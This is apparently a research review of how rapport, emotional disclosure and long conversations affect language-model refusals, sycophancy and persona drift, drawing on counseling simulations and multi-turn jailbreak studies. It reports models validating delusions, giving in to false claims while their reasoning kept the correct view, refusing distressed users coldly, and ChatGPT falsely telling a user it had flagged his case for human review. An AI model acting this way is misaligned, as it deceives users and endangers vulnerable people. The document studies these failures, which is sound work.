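Zhang and colleagues' explanation suggests that escalation matters more than length. They argue that many safety mechanisms work best when harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message, and that a multi-turn attack spreads it over several messages that each look innocent. By the time the request becomes specific, the model may already have accepted part of the framing. If they are right, a long conversation gives the user room to escalate, but should be fairly safe if the user doesn't.

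### A test that could separate length from rapport

A controlled test would end warm, neutral and cold conversations with the same request. Suppose a user is restoring an old boat and asks the model to forge a safety inspection certificate. In the warm version, the user has confided how much the boat means to the family, and the model has responded with sympathy. The user states the same facts plainly in the neutral version, and curtly and with some irritation in the cold one.

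All three conversations would be equally long, and the request would appear only once, at the end. Researchers would also run a short version of each, two turns long instead of forty, for example. Writing F for the failure rate on the final request, they could then calculate:

effect of length = F(neutral, long) − F(neutral, short)

effect of rapport = F(warm, long) − F(neutral, long)

The first difference would show whether forty uneventful turns weaken a refusal, and the second would show what warmth adds at the same length. If warmth made a larger difference after forty turns than after two, rapport would be building up over the conversation, as it does between people. If the irritation in the cold version raised the failure rate as much as warmth did, the cause would more likely be emotional language in general than a sense of mutual trust.

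The researchers would have to decide whether to write the model's replies in advance or let the model write its own. Prewritten replies keep every run identical up to the final request, but the model never takes part in any rapport. If the model writes its own replies, the conversation is more realistic, but the model may agree to small favors along the way, and those agreements could explain the result. Running both versions would show whether this choice affects the result.

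The judge should see only the final request and reply, so that the tone of the earlier conversation can't influence the grade. The sample also has to be large. With the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm, detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 20% would take about 200 conversations in each condition, and detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800. The conversations should cover many stories and requests.

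Kumarappan and Mujoo come closest to isolating the effect of length, because they kept the final request the same and counted one answer to it, but they lacked a neutral history for comparison. Meincke and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of tone, since they paired each persuasive appeal with a control of similar length, but their conversations lasted only a turn or two. Anthropic's tests use realistic long conversations without matching short versions. The single-turn and multi-turn rates from Cisco and AutoAdv don't hold the number of tries constant. OpenAI's October evaluation tracked safety as conversations grew longer, but only for users seeking self-harm or suicide instructions, and it had no neutral conversation for comparison.

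MT-JailBench already provides much of what a controlled test would need. It fixes the number of tries and the judge, and lets researchers replace the part that writes the user's messages while keeping everything else the same. They could write warm, neutral and cold versions of that part and add a condition with no earlier conversation.

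## What goes wrong when a user confides in a model as if it were a counselor?

Several research groups have tested what a model does when a distressed user confides in it as if it were a counselor. Experimenting on people in distress would be dangerous, so most have a second language model play the client. The conversations run for many turns, and the client usually reacts to what the model writes, which didn't happen in the persuasion studies. But the tests rarely include a client who has the same problem and doesn't confide, so they are better at showing how models fail than whether rapport caused the failure.

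### Endorsement or dangerous information?

For *Do No Harm*, researchers at Monash University and the University of Liverpool tested eight models with simulated counseling clients. Six were general models, including GPT-5.1 and several from the Llama and Qwen families, and the other two had further training on counseling conversations. The researchers built each client from collections of counseling dialogues, giving it a consistent personality, way of speaking and set of troubles. Each client adapted to the model's replies while pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting the model to endorse disordered eating or reveal information about self-harm.

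GPT-4o judged the replies and marked a reply unsafe if it showed harmful validation or any of three other failures. *Harmful content* is objectively dangerous information. *Compliance* means fulfilling the hidden goal. *Impersonation* means claiming to be a licensed clinician, or diagnosing the client without a disclaimer. One reply can show several of these failures.

The simulated clients succeeded in 71% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. The researchers also ran four general-purpose attacks with the same goals. One of them, Crescendo, which escalates gradually without playing a character, succeeded in 22% to 53% of attempts. The table shows how often each failure occurred, averaged over the eight models.

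| Failure | Simulated client | Gradual escalation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful validation | 44% | 13% | 31 |
| Compliance | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| Impersonation | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| Harmful content | 27% | 27% | 0 |

Harmful validation more than tripled, while dangerous information was exactly as common as before. This suggests that users who confide in a model mostly get more approval from it, not more dangerous information.

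The 15-point rise in compliance would be a weakened refusal in the strict sense if the models had provided prohibited help, but some of the hidden goals were endorsements, so a model could comply just by approving of something. In at least 30% of attempts with simulated clients, the model complied without producing harmful content (57% − 27%). The averages don't show how many of those replies were endorsements and how many were other kinds of help.

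A test of compliance alone would have missed many of the failures that the simulated clients caused. These clients succeeded in about 82% of attempts, including roughly a quarter of all attempts in which the model failed without fulfilling the client's goal. Crescendo succeeded in 45% of attempts on average, and nearly all of those successes involved compliance.

### How far to trust the comparison

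The 31-point gap in harmful validation may partly reflect how the attack chose its messages rather than the counseling setting. A second model picked each client message from several candidates, favoring those most likely to produce harmful validation or a subtle leak of information. Harmful content still didn't rise above Crescendo's 27%, even though the messages were also selected for leaks, so the lack of a difference in dangerous information is more convincing than the exact size of the validation gap.

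Another comparison attack, which used analogies and no simulated client, produced harmful validation in 25% of attempts and harmful content in 29%. So models also endorse harmful things without a confiding user. The choice of comparison also matters, since the simulated clients' lead in harmful validation shrinks from 31 percentage points to 19 against this attack.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also have contributed to the gap. Annotators with clinical experience agreed with it on 87.5% of the replies they checked, but they checked only 48, all from conversations with simulated clients, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o was equally accurate on the less emotional conversations. With a different rubric, designed for healthcare, the gap was much smaller, with failure rates of 67% to 88% for the simulated clients and 51% to 69% for Crescendo. However, that rubric counted everything short of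 a refusal as a failure, including a cautious and supportive reply, even though a flat refusal can itself hurt someone in distress.

The goals also limit the conclusion. They concerned self-harm, eating disorders, distorted thinking and resistance to treatment, where a model's approval can do harm even if it gives no dangerous information. *Do No Harm* provides no evidence about how a model would respond if someone confided in it for an hour and then asked for something quite different, such as malicious code.

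In the study, the two counseling models failed in 81% and 88% of attempts, well within the range of the six general models. These results give little support to the researchers' suggestion that training for therapeutic empathy predisposes a model to put rapport first.

### Accepting feelings and accepting beliefs

If endorsement is the main failure, it matters whether sympathy leads to it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test of this. The researchers created 30 fictional users based on features of 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion (for example, that the AI was sentient) and one with the same level of distress but no delusion. Both versions opened with the same casual turns, and the distress then grew until the user expressed thoughts of harming themselves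 or others. The researchers generated 4,200 16-turn conversations with six models.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The weaker models did recognize the distress. When the researchers asked models to assess it before replying, the models rated it as moderate about as often with a delusion as without one. But in the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, directed delusional users toward help in only 8.3% of turns, compared with 37.2% for users who were only distressed.

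Aquilina and colleagues also measured streaks of replies that accepted the user's premises. In the delusional conversations, longer streaks were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the distress-only conversations, longer streaks were associated with slightly more attempts (+0.26). Longer streaks of emotional validation were associated with fewer attempts in both kinds of conversation, to about the same extent. The researchers conclude that the specific danger comes from repeatedly accepting the delusional premise rather than from sympathizing with the feelings around it.

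That fits the distinction therapists draw between validating a feeling and agreeing with a belief. But the result is a correlation, and a model that tends to go along with users may both accept more premises and intervene less, without either causing the other. The result also doesn't show that emotional validation is harmless, since it too was correlated with fewer interventions.

### Fifty virtual patients

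Counselors also keep professional boundaries that have little to do with forbidden information. They don't promise a patient that nothing bad will happen, for example, or present themselves as the patient's only real support. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multi-Turn Mental Health Dialogues*, tested how long three models kept such boundaries. They created 50 virtual patients and had each talk to every model for up to 20 rounds, ending the conversation at the first breach.

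The researchers ran the whole test twice. Under fixed pressure, the patient followed a planned path from everyday troubles to more demanding requests, whatever the model replied. Under adaptive pressure, the patient responded to signs of weakness in the model's last reply. The models overstepped in 131 of 150 conversations under fixed pressure (87.3%) and 132 of 150 under adaptive pressure (88.0%). Adaptive pressure mainly made the models overstep sooner, after an average of 4.64 turns instead of 8.21.

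Cheng and colleagues describe a gradual drift from empathy into inappropriate reassurance. Their totals don't require one. If a model had a constant 9.8% chance of overstepping on each turn, the share of 20-turn conversations with a breach would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)²⁰ ≈ 0.87,

which matches the result under fixed pressure. The average breach would then come at turn 7.3, about one turn earlier than it did. Since the patients began with everyday matters that gave the models little occasion to overstep, a slight delay is unsurprising even if the models never weakened. Under adaptive pressure, breaches came much earlier than a constant rate would predict, and then about one conversation in eight held out to the end. That looks more like a patient quickly finding the weaknesses a model already has.

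Promises of certainty or zero risk, together with language that encouraged the patient to depend on the model, made up 69.5% of classifiable breaches under fixed pressure and 62.1% under adaptive pressure. An earlier version of the study, *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), found that direct medical advice and approval of self-harm were comparatively rare.

Reassurance can harm an anxious person. Someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder feels better after being told that everything will certainly be fine, but then finds uncertainty harder to bear and asks again. A counselor would try to break that cycle, while a chatbot can keep it going at any hour. Each reply would look kind to anyone who read it without the rest of the conversation.

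One can also doubt that every such reply should count as a breach. In a follow-up audit, a model from a different family reviewed 231 turns without seeing the original verdicts, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The audit confirmed 98.2% of the breaches in the sample. This shows that the replies met the criteria, but not that the criteria identify harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria, created and played the patients, and judged the replies, so a quirk in how it defines a boundary could affect the whole experiment.

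### What counts as harm?

The highest failure rates come from a test with a very broad definition of failure. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, classify a counselor's harmful replies by role as well as content. The roles depend on who starts the harm and how directly the counselor takes part:

| Role | Who starts the harm | The counselor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | counselor | direct |
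| Instigator | counselor | indirect |
| Facilitator | client | direct |
| Enabler | client | indirect |

Lee and colleagues combine four roles, including that of enabler, with seven kinds of harm: toxic language, false statements, gaslighting, encouraging dependence, blaming, treating normal feelings as illness, and dismissing the client's concerns. An enabler might reflect a client's false belief about a treatment and never correct it. Several of the harms, such as blaming clients or dismissing their concerns, are cold responses that rapport is unlikely to explain.

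A judge model scored each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and even a score of 2, labeled "Minimal Concern", counted as a failure. Eight models failed in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases. If a conversation didn't produce enough harm, the program revised its approach up to five times. Without those revisions, the failure rates were 53% to 87%.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show how much depends on these choices. It failed in 97.0% of cases in MHSafeEval, although the same judge recorded that it refused or redirected the client 85.9% of the time, so a model can evidently decline a request and still be marked harmful. When Aquilina and colleagues ran delusional conversations with the same model, it confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns and never enabled harm. The two studies tested for different faults, and only MHSafeEval kept revising its approach until it found some.

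The grading was also unreliable. Two experts each agreed with the judge model on at least 80% of the replies they rated, but most of those replies were harmful, so much of that agreement could have occurred by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the judge was only 0.33 and 0.39 out of 1. When Lee and colleagues had a second judge model decide whether the same replies were harmful, it agreed with the first on 41% to 62% of them, depending on the model that wrote the reply. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The near-total failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a distressed user would encounter serious harm, though the categories are useful for describing the harm that did occur.

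### What counselors noticed

People with clinical training can notice problems that a rubric leaves out. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), seven trained peer counselors spent 18 months instructing models to follow cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They talked to the models about their own concerns in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 further sessions, in which a model replied in the counselor's place to a client's words from a real, publicly available conversation.

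The researchers grouped the problems into 15 kinds of ethical violation, including validating unhealthy beliefs. In a session where the client seemed out of touch with reality, all three psychologists noted that the model had reinforced the client's thoughts when it should have challenged them. The counselors also objected to stock phrases of empathy, which might lead a lonely user to depend on the model. They considered these phrases deceptive because a model has no experience of its own to draw on.

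Many of the other complaints were about the opposite problem. The models lectured, offered solutions before they understood the problem, ignored clients' religion and culture, and sometimes suggested that clients had caused their own difficulties. When one client expressed loneliness and rejection, the model declined to help and gave no crisis resources, which one of the psychologists called a further rejection. The same model could therefore agree too readily with a client's beliefs while responding coldly to their distress.

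The study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. The models were old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. The study's strength is that the counselors found over-validation without trying to cause it. They were trying to build a good counselor, and they told the models to use a therapy that involves challenging harmful beliefs.

### Do simulated clients resemble real ones?

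Clinicians often find simulated clients believable, at least for a few lines. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. Twenty-seven clinicians then rated 488 exchanges for realism. They judged that 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial.

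The simulated users in that study, however, had instructions to draw out unsafe behavior, which most people seeking support do not try to do. A single exchange can sound natural even if the whole conversation pursues an aim that no real client would have. This also applies to *Do No Harm*, whose annotators preferred its clients' messages in 27 of 28 comparisons, because the alternatives were messages from other attacks rather than from real clients.

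The measured risk also depends on which models play the user and grade the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored concerning behavior from 1 to 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 when Anthropic models filled both roles. When an OpenAI model filled both, Claude's average rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest of the nine chatbots.

A simulated client can also match its assigned profile perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Three experts rated the simulated clients in *DiaCBT* (2025) as very accurate, but they were judging how well each client matched its profile. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) argues that most simulators model clients' thinking shallowly and fail to capture how resistance changes in response to a counselor. If so, a simulated client may keep pressing where a real one would withdraw, change the subject or leave. Language models aren't dependable judges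 of realism either. In *PatientAct* (2026), an automated judge ranked the simulators differently depending on which aspect of realism it was rating.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with alcohol use disorder whose scores for states such as hopelessness and confidence rose and fell with the AI therapist's replies. Across 369 sessions with six AI systems, they found cases of the AI therapists validating delusions and failing to calm a suicidal patient. They also point out that human actors, whom medical schools have long used as practice patients, have never been shown to predict which treatments will harm real patients. There is no obvious reason to expect simulated patients to predict this better.

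The most direct check uses real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly and had newer models write the next reply in each. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier analysis of such conversations, describes people who befriended a chatbot and believed they had discovered fantastical technologies together. The histories are long and peculiar, and Moore and colleagues doubt that simulations could easily produce such material.

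Even so, the models here too endorsed delusions far more often than they gave dangerous help. GPT-5.4 wrote the kind of reply that feeds delusions 15.6% of the time, but facilitated self-harm or violence less than 1% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 64.1% and 8.9%. When the researchers put 100 more of the earlier messages before an excerpt and adjusted for how the original chatbot had been behaving, delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points, replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4, and facilitation of harm showed no clear change. With 350 more messages, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

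Unlike the simulations, these tests use real users' words, but those users were replying to a different chatbot, usually GPT-4o. With a newer model, the conversation might never have reached the same point. The replay also leaves out the standing instructions and memory of past chats that a commercial chatbot may have. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, it produced delusional replies 50.3% of the time, down from 86.2% in the original conversations. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the excerpts for their bad replies, but the missing context may also have contributed.

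## Do earlier disclosures make a model more agreeable later?

In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed *social penetration theory*, which explains how people become close by revealing more about themselves. Disclosure varies in breadth (the range of topics two people discuss) and depth (how private the information is). People usually reveal more private information gradually, depending partly on how the other person responds. Later experiments found that answering a series of increasingly personal questions can make people feel close, while small talk doesn't have the same effect.

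If language models respond to disclosure as people do, someone who has gradually confided in a model might later get a more agreeable answer to an ordinary remark. Existing chat records can't show whether this happens, because people who disclose more may also talk for longer and about different things. For *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the disclosures according to a plan and ended different conversations with the same message.

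### One message, several histories

The researchers defined four depths of disclosure: public facts, personal preferences, matters of personal meaning, and emotional vulnerability. A designer might mention some sketches, then a love of handling prototypes, then doubts about wanting a promotion, and finally a fear of being exposed as a fraud. A language model played 42 characters, each combining a topic, such as career or family, with a vulnerability, such as a fear of abandonment. It wrote each message at an assigned depth, and the model being tested wrote its own replies.

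Kwok and colleagues compared two pairs of conversation histories. In the first pair, one history had disclosures that rose from public facts to vulnerability, and the other had disclosures that were vulnerable throughout. In the second, one had disclosures that fell from vulnerability to public facts, and the other had only factual disclosures. They added the same probe message to both histories in a pair, using one probe for each depth of disclosure, and scored the replies on 26 measures of how a model relates to a user. Across four models (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol), this made 832 comparisons (2 pairs × 4 probes × 4 models × 26 measures).

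After correction for multiple testing, 119 of the 832 comparisons (14.3%) showed a difference. Even when the probe contained only public facts, 14.9% of comparisons differed. The share ranged from 5.3% for Phi-4 to 25.5% for Qwen3-32B.

The most sensitive measure was *framing*, which records whether a model accepts the assumptions in a user's account or questions them. It comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of *social sycophancy*, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image. A model can flatter a user this way even when the user has said nothing false. In one *ELEPHANT* test, models responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models affirmed an average of 42% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

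The test also scores emotional validation and indirectness (hedging where a clear statement is needed). *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also describes a measure of moral sycophancy, which uses pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. Kwok and colleagues left this measure out because it didn't suit their conversations.

Framing differed in 18 of 32 comparisons, typically by about 14 percentage points. *ELEPHANT*'s validation measure differed in only 4 of 32, and a validation measure from another benchmark in only 1. The earlier disclosures therefore affected whether a model accepted the user's account more than whether it offered comfort. A test that combined the two would have obscured this difference. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes earlier sycophancy research for not distinguishing between acknowledging a concern and endorsing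 an unsupported claim, and proposes a test that scores validation separately.

### Do the differences mean more agreement?

The tables for these comparisons give the size of each difference but not its direction, so the 18 framing differences don't show that confiding makes a model more accepting. In one of the paper's examples, the user who had confided more got a less agreeable reply. In both versions, the user told Qwen3-32B about concentrating on work and climbing. When earlier disclosures had increased gradually, the model called this a smart way to manage energy. When the user had been vulnerable throughout, it described the same activities as a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

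In another example, GPT-4.1 became more comforting after a vulnerable disclosure. It answered a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement before the disclosure, and a similar remark with emotional reassurance afterward.

Kwok and colleagues do report the direction of the differences in a separate comparison, between eight models and the human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. They matched the two by how the depth of disclosure changed over time. All eight models validated more often than the humans, by 26 to 48 percentage points, and scored higher on agreement. The results for framing were mixed. The models ranged from 2 points below the humans to 25 above when disclosures became deeper, and from 24 below to 19 above when they became shallower. So a model can validate far more than a person does and still question the user's account more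 often.

This comparison can't show how an earlier disclosure affects a later reply, because the people in the human conversations had different problems from the simulated users. Only 39 human conversations matched the rising pattern, too few to reliably show how most of the behaviors changed over time.

### Is it the gradual build-up that matters?

Where possible, the researchers varied one feature of a history at a time to find out which mattered. The table lists how many results differed in each case.

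| What varied | Results that differed |
|---|---|
| Depth of the deepest disclosure, total exposure held fixed (two tests) | 5 of 416 and 8 of 416 |
| When the deepest disclosure came | 8 of about 375 |
| Order of disclosures in a rising history | 5 of 416 |
| Order of disclosures in a falling history | 1 of 416 |
| Average depth, deepest disclosure held fixed | 10 of 1,248 |
| Depth and number of deep turns together | 85 of 416 |

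Shuffling the order of the disclosures made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that a gradual build-up is what changes a model's behavior. However, none of the shuffled versions of the rising history tested a sudden leap, because all of them still ended by moving from personal meaning to vulnerability.

The tests of average depth come closer to testing this question. In one set of histories, a single vulnerable disclosure came after either public facts alone or public facts and some personal preferences. The second, more gradual sequence made no detectable difference to any of the 416 results.

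The pace of disclosure matters between people because someone who hears a confession from a near-stranger may feel uncomfortable and withdraw. Pace may affect models differently, since a model has only the text of the conversation to go on and no earlier discomfort to overcome.

Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated exposure to deeper disclosure matters more than its order or its deepest point. The 85 differences came from comparing the history that had the most vulnerable turns to one that had only public facts. The two histories differed in depth and in the number of deep turns, so the experiment can't separate those effects, and the researchers add that recency may have played a part. Still, several vulnerable messages had more effect than one, which changed little.

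Several vulnerable messages also tell a model more about the user's troubles. Qwen's remark about a shield drew on what the user had said earlier, and a good counselor might have made a similar connection. The study doesn't include a history that describes the same troubles in a detached tone, so it can't separate the effect of intimacy from the effect of information.

It also didn't test refusals, since none of its 26 measures records whether a model provides prohibited help.

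### How long does the effect last?

In another experiment, disclosures became more personal, reaching vulnerability by the seventh turn, and then returned to public facts for four turns. Kwok and colleagues compared these conversations with purely factual ones. At the seventh turn, they found 38 differences between the two types of conversation, counting each model and measure separately. Four turns later, 30 were still detectable, and the median difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

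Differences selected because they are large will inevitably shrink somewhat. To check for this, the researchers repeatedly identified the differences in half the characters and measured the decline in the other half. The effect still faded in all 100 estimates. At the fitted rates, Phi-4 kept 38% of the initial difference after four turns and Qwen3-32B kept 78%.

Sometimes the lasting effect of a disclosure was caution. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then spent four turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user mentioned having to find the project's grading criteria, the model advised stopping if the search brought on another attack and asking a trusted adult for help. In the factual conversation, the model gave only scheduling advice. A model that stays cautious in this way may be more likely to refuse a risky request later.

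The main findings depend partly on imperfect conversations, since about 29% of those used in these experiments contained at least one message that missed its intended depth. Excluding these conversations reduced the number of differences in the first experiment from 119 to 79, although the smaller sample may explain part of the drop. Three of the four tested models also served as the judges.

### What repeated disagreement does

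Most research on sycophancy over several turns has studied users who argue. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a test with 500 five-turn conversations and recorded how soon a model adopted the user's view. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues extended that approach to 25 turns and had a language model play the user, so that each challenge responded to the tested model's last reply. The simulated user defended a false factual claim or a stereotype and never conceded.

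A model counted as collapsed once it stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the commercial models had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

| Model | False claims: 5 turns | False claims: 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | Stereotypes: 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
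| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

These totals can only rise with length, so the collapse rate among conversations that haven't yet collapsed is again more informative. For false claims, the four models together collapsed in 42% of conversations within five turns. Of the remaining conversations, 47% collapsed in the next five turns, and the rate then fell to 23%, 14% and 13% in the following blocks of five. Persistence therefore seems to have helped mostly by giving the user more chances.

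The content of the challenges also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to 50% of false claims within five turns when the user adapted to its replies, but to only 20% when the user followed a fixed script of the same length.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false claims. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training explicitly penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend ordinary facts. If so, results about factual agreement will tend to overstate how easily the same pressure overcomes a trained refusal. However, the stereotype test could miss a collapse. It didn't count a reply that advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a threat, because the reply never affirmed the stereotype.

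The models often gave in without being persuaded. Where their written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases where they gave in, depending on the model and type of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro first agreed on the twelfth turn, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a planned correction that the reply left out.

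Other evidence conflicts on whether more turns make a model more agreeable. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three small open models it tested agreed with wrong opinions more over several rounds than in one. In two of them, pushback with no opinion or argument had the least effect. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, pressure over several turns reduced sycophancy in the models' reasoning on all but one set of questions.

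### Emotional appeals

Tang and colleagues also sorted the user's challenges by type. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 25.6% of appeals to credibility, 20.0% of challenges based on faulty logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements.

That gap is large, but the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering or on questions where the model was weakest. Assigning the type of appeal at random would remove this problem. The emotional arguments also came from a user who refused to concede a point, which is very different from a counselor trying to build trust.

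According to Kwok and colleagues, Jiayi Li and others found in 2026 that emotional framing in the message a model is answering increases sycophancy. The disclosure experiments instead kept that message the same and changed what came before it.

### What a chatbot remembers about the user

Chatbots may also carry personal details from one conversation to the next. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects including coursework, coding, travel and emotional well-being.

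The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's chat history, and with a short profile based on that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows the sycophancy rate without history, in percent, and the change from that rate in percentage points.

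| Model | No history | With chat history | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

A brief profile affected three of the models much more than the full conversations did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence agreement more than the personal information does. GPT-5.1 received both the profile and the instruction without becoming noticeably more agreeable.

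The researchers also tested the models with an impersonal history of the same length, made by joining unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. The refusal experiments on long conversations lacked this comparison. The impersonal history raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The students' own chats raised it by 4, 12 and 25 points in the same models. Much of the increase therefore required no personal information, and only Llama showed a sizable extra rise with a student's own history.

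Personal information mattered more when the researchers asked for explanations of political issues. A history alone didn't bring Claude Sonnet 4's or GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations closer to a student's views, but the explanations did move closer when the model could infer those views accurately. A model has to detect a user's opinions before it can tailor an answer to them, whereas it can take the user's side in a quarrel without knowing anything about the user.

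### The Allan Brooks transcripts

These experiments use short, artificial or everyday conversations. Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts show what can happen in a much longer and more intense exchange. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained them with Brooks's permission and analyzed more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT spent nearly a month in the spring of 2025 encouraging Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

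When Brooks realized that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT said it had flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later it added that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of this.

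By then Brooks no longer trusted ChatGPT, but it was still telling him what he wanted to hear. Its false assurances therefore didn't depend on him still feeling rapport, though the weeks of earlier conversation may have influenced them. A long history may not have been necessary either, since a chatbot can invent abilities for itself in its first reply. Adler describes another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

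The case shows that a commercial chatbot could support a false and frightening story for weeks. It can't show how often that happens, especially since Brooks's transcripts became known because the outcome was so bad. The transcripts also can't show which part of the history was responsible. Brooks trusted ChatGPT, had sent it a great many messages, and was discussing a story it had helped to write. Any of these could have made it more likely to endorse the story again. Researchers could test this by giving a model one of his later messages with different parts of the history removed. Moore and colleagues did something similar with other users' chats and found that adding earlier messages made delusional replies only slightly more common.

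## Does emotional or introspective talk move a model out of its default persona?

ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks for weeks, which seems out of character for a helpful assistant. One possible explanation is persona drift, meaning that the model may have stopped acting as the character its developers trained it to be as the conversation got stranger. If refusing is part of that character, a model that drifts away from it could also lose its tendency to refuse.

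Pretraining text contains all kinds of characters, and later training gets a model to write as one in particular, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the numbers a model computes as it writes, then tracked it through several kinds of conversation, including some that resembled therapy.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

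A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, and revises them layer by layer before it predicts the next token. The list gives a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Earlier researchers had found that some traits, including sycophancy, correspond to directions in this space.

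Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model identified the answers in which the model took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a *role vector*. They also collected answers to the same questions from each model acting as itself.

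The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between two averages:

axis = (average activations of the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The *projection* of a reply onto the axis measures how far its activations lie in the Assistant's direction. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *h* is a list of activations, the projection is

⟨*h*, *v*⟩ = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + …

A high projection means the model is close to its default persona, and a low projection means it is more like a character it has taken on.

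The axis doesn't depend on the researchers' decision to compare the Assistant with everything else. They also left the Assistant out and calculated the single direction that best separated the other roles. In all three models, this direction closely matched the Assistant Axis, running from roles like evaluator and consultant to roles like bard and ghost. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the Assistant end, the model became more likely to invent a human name and life story.

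A model can evidently be warm and sound like a counselor while remaining the Assistant. Llama's default activations were especially similar to those for the traits "patient" and "supportive". When the researchers pushed two pretrained models, which had no chat training, toward the Assistant end of this axis, the models more often described their purpose as that of a therapist, consultant or similar professional.

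### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues measured how the projection changes during conversations in which another model played a user who wanted help with coding or writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each of the four kinds, with up to 15 turns, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. All three tested models stayed near their default persona in the coding and writing conversations but drifted far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones.

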